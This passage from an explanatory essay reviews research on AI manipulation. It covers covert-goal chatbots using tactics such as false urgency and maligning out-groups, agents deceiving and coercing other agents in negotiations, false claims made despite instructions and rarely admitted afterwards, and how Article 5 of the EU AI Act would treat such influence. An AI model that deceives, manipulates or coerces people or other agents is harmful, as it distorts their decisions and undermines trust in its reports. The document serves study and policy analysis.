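- maligning an out-group
- making people doubt the information around them
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
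- pressure to conform
- false urgency

It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of responses when the model was told to use such tactics, and in 8.8% when it had only the covert goal.

The researchers measured outcomes by counting changes in belief and behaviour. They call this *persuasive* efficacy, not manipulative efficacy, because a good argument could have caused any of these changes. The table shows two of their four outcomes. The figures for switching sides include only people who began opposed to the side the model or cards favoured.

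| Subject and outcome | Information cards | Model with covert goal only | Model with manipulative tactics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: gave up money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: gave up money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

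Akbulut and colleagues report these effects as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In finance, the odds of switching sides were 3.05 times as high after a chat with the covert-goal model as after reading the cards, and 3.44 times as high when the model had instructions to manipulate. The same two ratios were 1.83 and 2.10 for policy, and 0.79 and 1.42 for health. The effect on money was statistically reliable only in finance.

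#### Whether the tactics explained the changes

In the policy experiments, the instruction to manipulate more than tripled the share of responses containing a tactic, but made no reliable difference to any of the four outcomes. Across all three subjects, it made a reliable difference in three of twelve comparisons. All three were in finance and health, where the researchers didn't count tactics, so it isn't clear that tactics caused those differences.

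Results also varied by tactic. People changed their beliefs more often in conversations where the model maligned an out-group or cast doubt on other sources, and less often where it appealed to fear or guilt. The model may have appealed to fear or guilt mainly when people were already resisting, so the lower rate doesn't show that these appeals backfire. The researchers also didn't correct for the number of correlations they tested.

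The count of tactics is less certain than the count of people who switched sides. The judging model agreed with experts about 95% of the time on clear examples, but with lay raters only 57% of the time on deliberately difficult cases. On those difficult cases, experts agreed weakly with the judging model and no better than chance with the lay raters. Asking participants wouldn't have helped much either. In the policy experiments, they rated the model with manipulative tactics 3.50 out of 5 for balance and the other version 3.70, and found the two equally helpful.

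The outcome figures have a different weakness because they depend on the cards. In health, the cards looked like reviews from a focus group and were unusually persuasive. People who already leaned towards the favoured supplement, or had no preference, strengthened their view in 58% of cases after reading the cards and 50% after talking to the covert-goal model. The lower figure doesn't mean the model had no influence, just as a score of zero didn't mean the racketeer had none.

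The figures also do not measure whether anyone was worse off. The model promoted the safe fund to some people and the risky fund to others, and a switch in either direction counted equally. Akbulut and colleagues use these changes as a proxy for harmful outcomes because causing real harm would have been unethical.

#### Detectors and belief change

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) compared existing tests for manipulation with actual changes in belief. They had 1,035 people ask the language model GPT-4o for advice on everyday matters such as loneliness and investing. In some conversations, the model had a hidden aim, either harmful or benign. The researchers then applied nine scores from earlier work on detecting manipulation, deception and persuasion.

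Only one of the nine scores, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a statistically reliable correlation with the size of the belief change, and that correlation was just 0.14. The other eight correlations were between −0.05 and 0.04. Shen and colleagues point out that this doesn't make the detectors useless, since manipulation may fail to change beliefs and subtle steering may change them a great deal. But detectors that made many mistakes would also produce weak correlations. GPT-4o generated all the scores, so the weak correlations may partly reflect its limits as a judge.

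### Influence between language-model agents

Smith and colleagues studied attempts by one language-model agent to influence another. They define *persuasion* as providing information, arguments or framings that lead the target to prefer the requested action. *Deception* means introducing false information into the target's reasoning. *Coercion* means threatening and imposing costs, which the target complies to avoid.

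In an experiment by Smith and colleagues, two agents negotiated a meeting time for their users. One agent, the influencer, scored 1 for getting its preferred time, 0.5 for an acceptable compromise, and 0 for a bad time or no agreement. When the researchers told it to negotiate fairly, it got its preferred time in only 2.7% of runs.

| Instruction to the influencer | Got its preferred slot | No meeting arranged |
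| --- | --- | --- |
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% |

Deception raised the average score by 0.29, while persuasion barely changed it. One preferred slot and one breakdown average 0.5, the same as two compromises, so persuasion's successes and failures cancelled out. Coercion had a similar problem, although its negotiations were limited to eight turns instead of twelve, which may have caused some of the breakdowns.

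In tests where one agent had to approve or reject another's proposals, approval rose by about 36 percentage points for deception, 18 for persuasion and 15 for coercion. In both settings, a single measure was used for all three kinds of influence, so the labels had to come from the influencer's instructions and graders.

The influencers' instructions alone would have been a poor guide to their behavior. In the approval tests, influencers told to persuade without fabricating anything still made false claims in 57% of conversations. Even that figure excludes claims that the scenario's documents neither supported nor contradicted.

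To separate lies from mistakes, Smith and colleagues also asked the influencer afterwards whether it had said anything it believed to be false. One model admitted to 18% of its false claims and another to all of them. An admission is some evidence of intent, but a model that rarely admits to lying may be less honest when asked, rather than mistaken more often.

### Disagreement over where manipulation begins

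The two research teams would classify some messages differently. Suppose a chatbot truthfully tells a man that nearly everyone on his street supports a policy, to get him to conform. Akbulut and colleagues count pressure to conform as a manipulative tactic, while Smith and colleagues count social pressure as a persuasion technique. They also disagree about lies, which Akbulut and colleagues treat as a special case of manipulation and Smith and colleagues treat as a separate category.

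The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, says researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and separate it from legitimate influence. It says experts often define manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. Rational persuasion, by contrast, uses honest, rational arguments, so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. An open guilt trip is one difficult case, because the target may fully understand what is happening.

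The review's summary of "manipulation capabilities" includes very different kinds of influence. In one experiment, conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points, which the review calls arguably beneficial persuasion. In another, an AI system sabotaged people's work and raised their error rate by 40 points. The effect sizes alone don't show that one system may have helped people and the other harmed them.

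Bengio and colleagues also say that researchers don't know whether AI systems are equally good at inducing true and false beliefs. This matters because, in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the most persuasive prompt made some models less accurate. The disagreement over definitions also matters in practice, because a company can't monitor its model for manipulation without deciding what to look for, and a broad definition could restrict useful applications in education or emotional support.

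### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative systems under Article 5(1)(a). Radel-Cormann, of the European Audiovisual Observatory, dates the application of the ban to 2 February 2025. The wording in RGPD's *Prohibited AI practices* can be divided into six conditions:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
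3. The objective or effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group.
4. The distortion works by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
5. This causes them to take a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
6. The result is significant harm to them or to others, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *Prohibited practices* that a system is prohibited only if it meets all the conditions. Its examples include chatbots that promote self-harm. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban aren't binding and leave authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice (*Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*).

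#### Behaviour and the baseline

An influence score could help to show that a system distorted behaviour, but under the Act a court would also have to ask what the person would have decided without the impairment. That isn't necessarily what she would have decided without the system. For example, a chatbot might give a woman a good argument for a policy and then make her feel guilty for opposing it. If the argument alone would have convinced her, the guilt didn't change her decision.

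This choice makes a large difference in the DeepMind experiments. In policy conversations, the share of people who switched was 18 percentage points higher with the model with manipulative tactics than with the cards, but only about 3 points higher than with the model with just a covert goal. The second comparison is closer to what the Act requires, though it isn't exact because the covert-goal model also used manipulative tactics in some responses.

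The focus on decisions can also miss changes in preferences. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) criticised a draft with similar wording because a system could change people's preferences long before it changed their behaviour. The woman whose app taught her to prefer videos to books might not make any identifiable decision for months, and by then its cause would be hard to prove.

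#### Reasoning and informed decisions

The requirement that the influence impair an informed decision resembles the rational-agency condition. It excludes the surgeon who honestly gives both survival and death rates, even if her patient then refuses treatment and dies. It also excludes a system that changes behaviour only by removing a practical obstacle, as the guide did when he cleared the tree.

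Franklin and colleagues complained that the draft left several key terms undefined. They proposed that an informed decision requires comprehension, accurate information, an understanding of the AI's influence and freedom from manipulation. The first three are useful guides for a court, but the fourth makes it circular to define manipulation in terms of informed decisions.

Coercion fits the wording badly. Suppose a program tells a man that it will publish his private photographs unless he pays. The threat works because he understands his options perfectly. A court might still call it a manipulative technique, but it would be difficult to show that the program impaired his ability to make an *informed* decision. Ordinary blackmail laws seem to fit this case better.

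#### Intent

Lawyers have read the guidelines differently on intent. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) says the ban doesn't require human intent to deceive, only that the AI system uses the prohibited techniques. But Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) says the ban covers purposefully manipulative techniques only if the system's provider or deployer intends to cause significant harm.

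The difference could decide the case of the recommender that learned to make people angry. Suppose the posts it showed impaired users' judgement and caused serious harm, but the engineers wanted only clicks. The ban might apply on DLA Piper's reading, but not on Privacy World's. The words "or the effect" support the broader reading. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, changes to the original proposal extended the ban to harmful changes in behaviour that nobody intended. But the word "purposefully" must still have some meaning, and it is unclear whose purpose counts.

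#### Significant harm

The harm condition works like a benefit test with a high threshold, so it allows manipulation that helps people or does them little harm. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* gives examples of systems unlikely to cause significant harm, including one that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking and one that deceives people with simulated phishing messages to teach them about online fraud.

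These exceptions seem sensible, but they don't depend on whether the person agreed to the influence. The 2023 draft that Franklin and colleagues examined exempted approved therapeutic uses with specific informed consent, but the final article has no such clause. A smoker who never agreed to subliminal messages could therefore be manipulated by them without any breach of this ban if significant harm was unlikely.

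Suppose the guide at the fork is an AI system in a navigation app, and anyone who takes the road to the fallen bridge is likely to be badly hurt. The table shows how the conditions combine in this case under the most straightforward reading of the article, although a court might disagree.

| What the app does | Uses a prohibited technique | Impairs an informed decision | Makes significant harm likely | Likely result |
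| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lies to send the traveller to the fallen bridge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Banned |
| Gives the same false directions by mistake | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Probably not banned |
| Uses a frightening story to send him to the standing bridge | Probably | Yes | No | Not banned |
| Openly threatens a small charge for using the other road | Unclear | Probably not | No | Not banned |

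All four acts could have the same influence score. The Act bans only the first. The other three are quite different from one another, but the Act isn't meant to give each kind of influence its own label.

Most of the DeepMind conversations would probably fall below the Act's threshold for harm too, since participants had little more than a small bonus to lose. Akbulut and colleagues deliberately looked for effects below that threshold, partly because small harms to individuals can add up across a society. An app that tricked a million people out of one euro each would take a million euros without seriously harming any of them. The article does mention harm to a group, but it doesn't specify whether losses that are trivial for each person can be significant in total.
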